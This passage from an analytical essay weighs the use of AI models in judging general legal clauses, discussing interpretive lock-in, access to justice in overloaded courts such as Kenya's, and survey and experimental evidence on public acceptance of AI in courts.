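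Posner made the point in more practical terms, telling his audience that when a case is so close that it could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". He also stressed that judges belong to a system of courts that respond to each other and to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce with a machine. Judge Shull did toss a coin, but he was an identifiable person whom a higher court could remove.

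### Norms that have to change

General clauses are meant to let changes in social norms into the law, but a model trained on old text might hold those changes back. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related risk, which they call interpretive lock-in. A system settles on one reading of an open term, people reuse the result, and the reading gradually becomes the default. Courts face the same risk because they follow precedent, but they have developed ways to limit it, such as deciding a case on narrow grounds or postponing a question until a suitable dispute arises.

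A simplified example shows how the problem could reinforce itself. Suppose a country's courts have published 1,000 rulings on a certain kind of cancellation fee. They upheld the fee in the first 800 and struck it down in the latest 200, because people had come to see it as exploitative. A model that followed the more common result would uphold the next fee. If it decided 200 more cases this way, the record would contain 1,000 rulings upholding the fee and 200 striking it down, and a new model trained on that record would be even more likely to uphold it.

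No current model simply counts rulings, and one that received the latest judgments with their dates might well detect the change. Developers also replace their models far more often than countries replace their judges, so a model's information could be more up to date than a judge's. The worry is more serious for changes that have not reached the courts yet. Some judge has to be the first to hold that an accepted practice has become unfair or careless, as presumably happened with not wearing a seat belt. Models have been found to underestimate how much norms differ between societies, so they might also underestimate how much norms change over time, but that is only a guess.

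A judge who merely consults a model can still be the first to depart from the old view. But if most judges receive the same advice, only those who depart from it will have to explain why. That would make the law somewhat less likely to change, even if judges never formally delegate their discretion.

### The cost of keeping models out

The alternative to a model in these objections is a conscientious judge with time to think, but many people have no access to such a judge. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* cites estimates that 1.5 billion people struggle to obtain justice and that Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. Wealthier systems have shortages too. Howard mentioned that two of the nine seats on his court were vacant, and that it had lacked a full bench for over a decade.

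Without an AI-assisted decision, a customer who wants to recover a $60 cancellation fee may realistically have to give up. However carefully a judge would apply a general clause, it does little for a customer who cannot afford to invoke it. Busy courts also take shortcuts that are worse than using a good model. The Kenyan study cites evidence that judges' chambers rely, without acknowledging it, on legal analysis by anonymous Wikipedia editors.

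This argument works best for small, repetitive disputes, where the courts have already settled most of what the clause requires and a person can appeal to a human judge. It does not support using a model to decide new kinds of case, which are rare and will affect many later ones. There is also a danger that the lower cost will be used to justify sending poorer litigants to a model while richer ones still get a judge. Whether that would improve on the present position depends on how good the model's decisions are and how easily people can appeal.

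### What people would accept

Zhang and Xu argue that people accept models for technical tasks and reject them for tasks that require value judgments. They did not run a survey of their own. They collected figures that other organisations had published, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and arranged them by task. Some of the main ones are:

| Task | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 79% | Lawyers who use language-model tools |
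| Contract review | 74% | Respondents who use such tools |
| Legal advice | 83% | Professionals who consider it inappropriate for AI to give it |
| Representing clients in court | 96% | Respondents who think this "goes too far" |
| Supporting judicial decisions | 35% | Trust in the judicial system |
| Recommending sentences | 17% or more | How often specialist legal AI tools produce false information |

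The figures measure different things in different groups, so they do not form a scale of acceptance. The first two are about use, the next two are about disapproval, and the last is an error rate. The 35 per cent is particularly doubtful because it matches the figure the polling company Gallup reported in 2024 for Americans' confidence in their courts in general. If it comes from there, it has nothing to do with AI. Zhang and Xu also cite better evidence for the same row, an experiment with 1,800 participants, who preferred judges relying purely on their own expertise.

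They attribute the pattern to a difference between tasks that process existing knowledge under clear rules and tasks that require practical wisdom. They argue that consistency, a virtue in the first kind of task, looks like indifference to the individual case in the second. This is plausible, but simpler explanations also fit the figures. A lawyer can check a search result in a minute, a mistake in court is more serious than a mistake in research, and lawyers have an obvious interest in believing that no machine should represent clients.

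The Kenyan study is much better designed, although it tests a narrower question. In a nationally representative sample, 2,246 participants each read four short cases about people who had broken or complied with a rule. In one, the government bans motorcycle and bicycle taxis, known as bodabodas, from shopping malls to prevent injuries to shoppers. Martin rides his into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court then decides whether he violated the rule, "guided by legal research" from either a human researcher or a special computer program. The study varied the source of the research and whether the court followed the rule's wording or its purpose. Participants rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from 1 to 5.

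People rated decisions guided by a human 3.51 on average and those guided by a program 3.49. A statistical comparison favoured, by about 25 to 1, the explanation that the source of the guidance made no difference. People cared more about how the court read the rule, and gave decisions that followed its purpose 3.59 and those that followed its wording 3.40. They rated the program's help slightly lower in only one of the four cases, which was about sleeping in a train station.

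This is good evidence that Kenyans do not object to AI as a judge's research assistant, but it does not show that they would accept an AI judge. The study cites earlier research in which people considered machine judges less legitimate than human ones at resolving disputed facts. The cases also involved rules with a stated purpose, so participants could see what the court was supposed to achieve. A general clause often doesn't make that clear. Someone who accepts a program's help in deciding whether Martin broke the bodaboda rule might object if it had helped decide that their own contract was fair.
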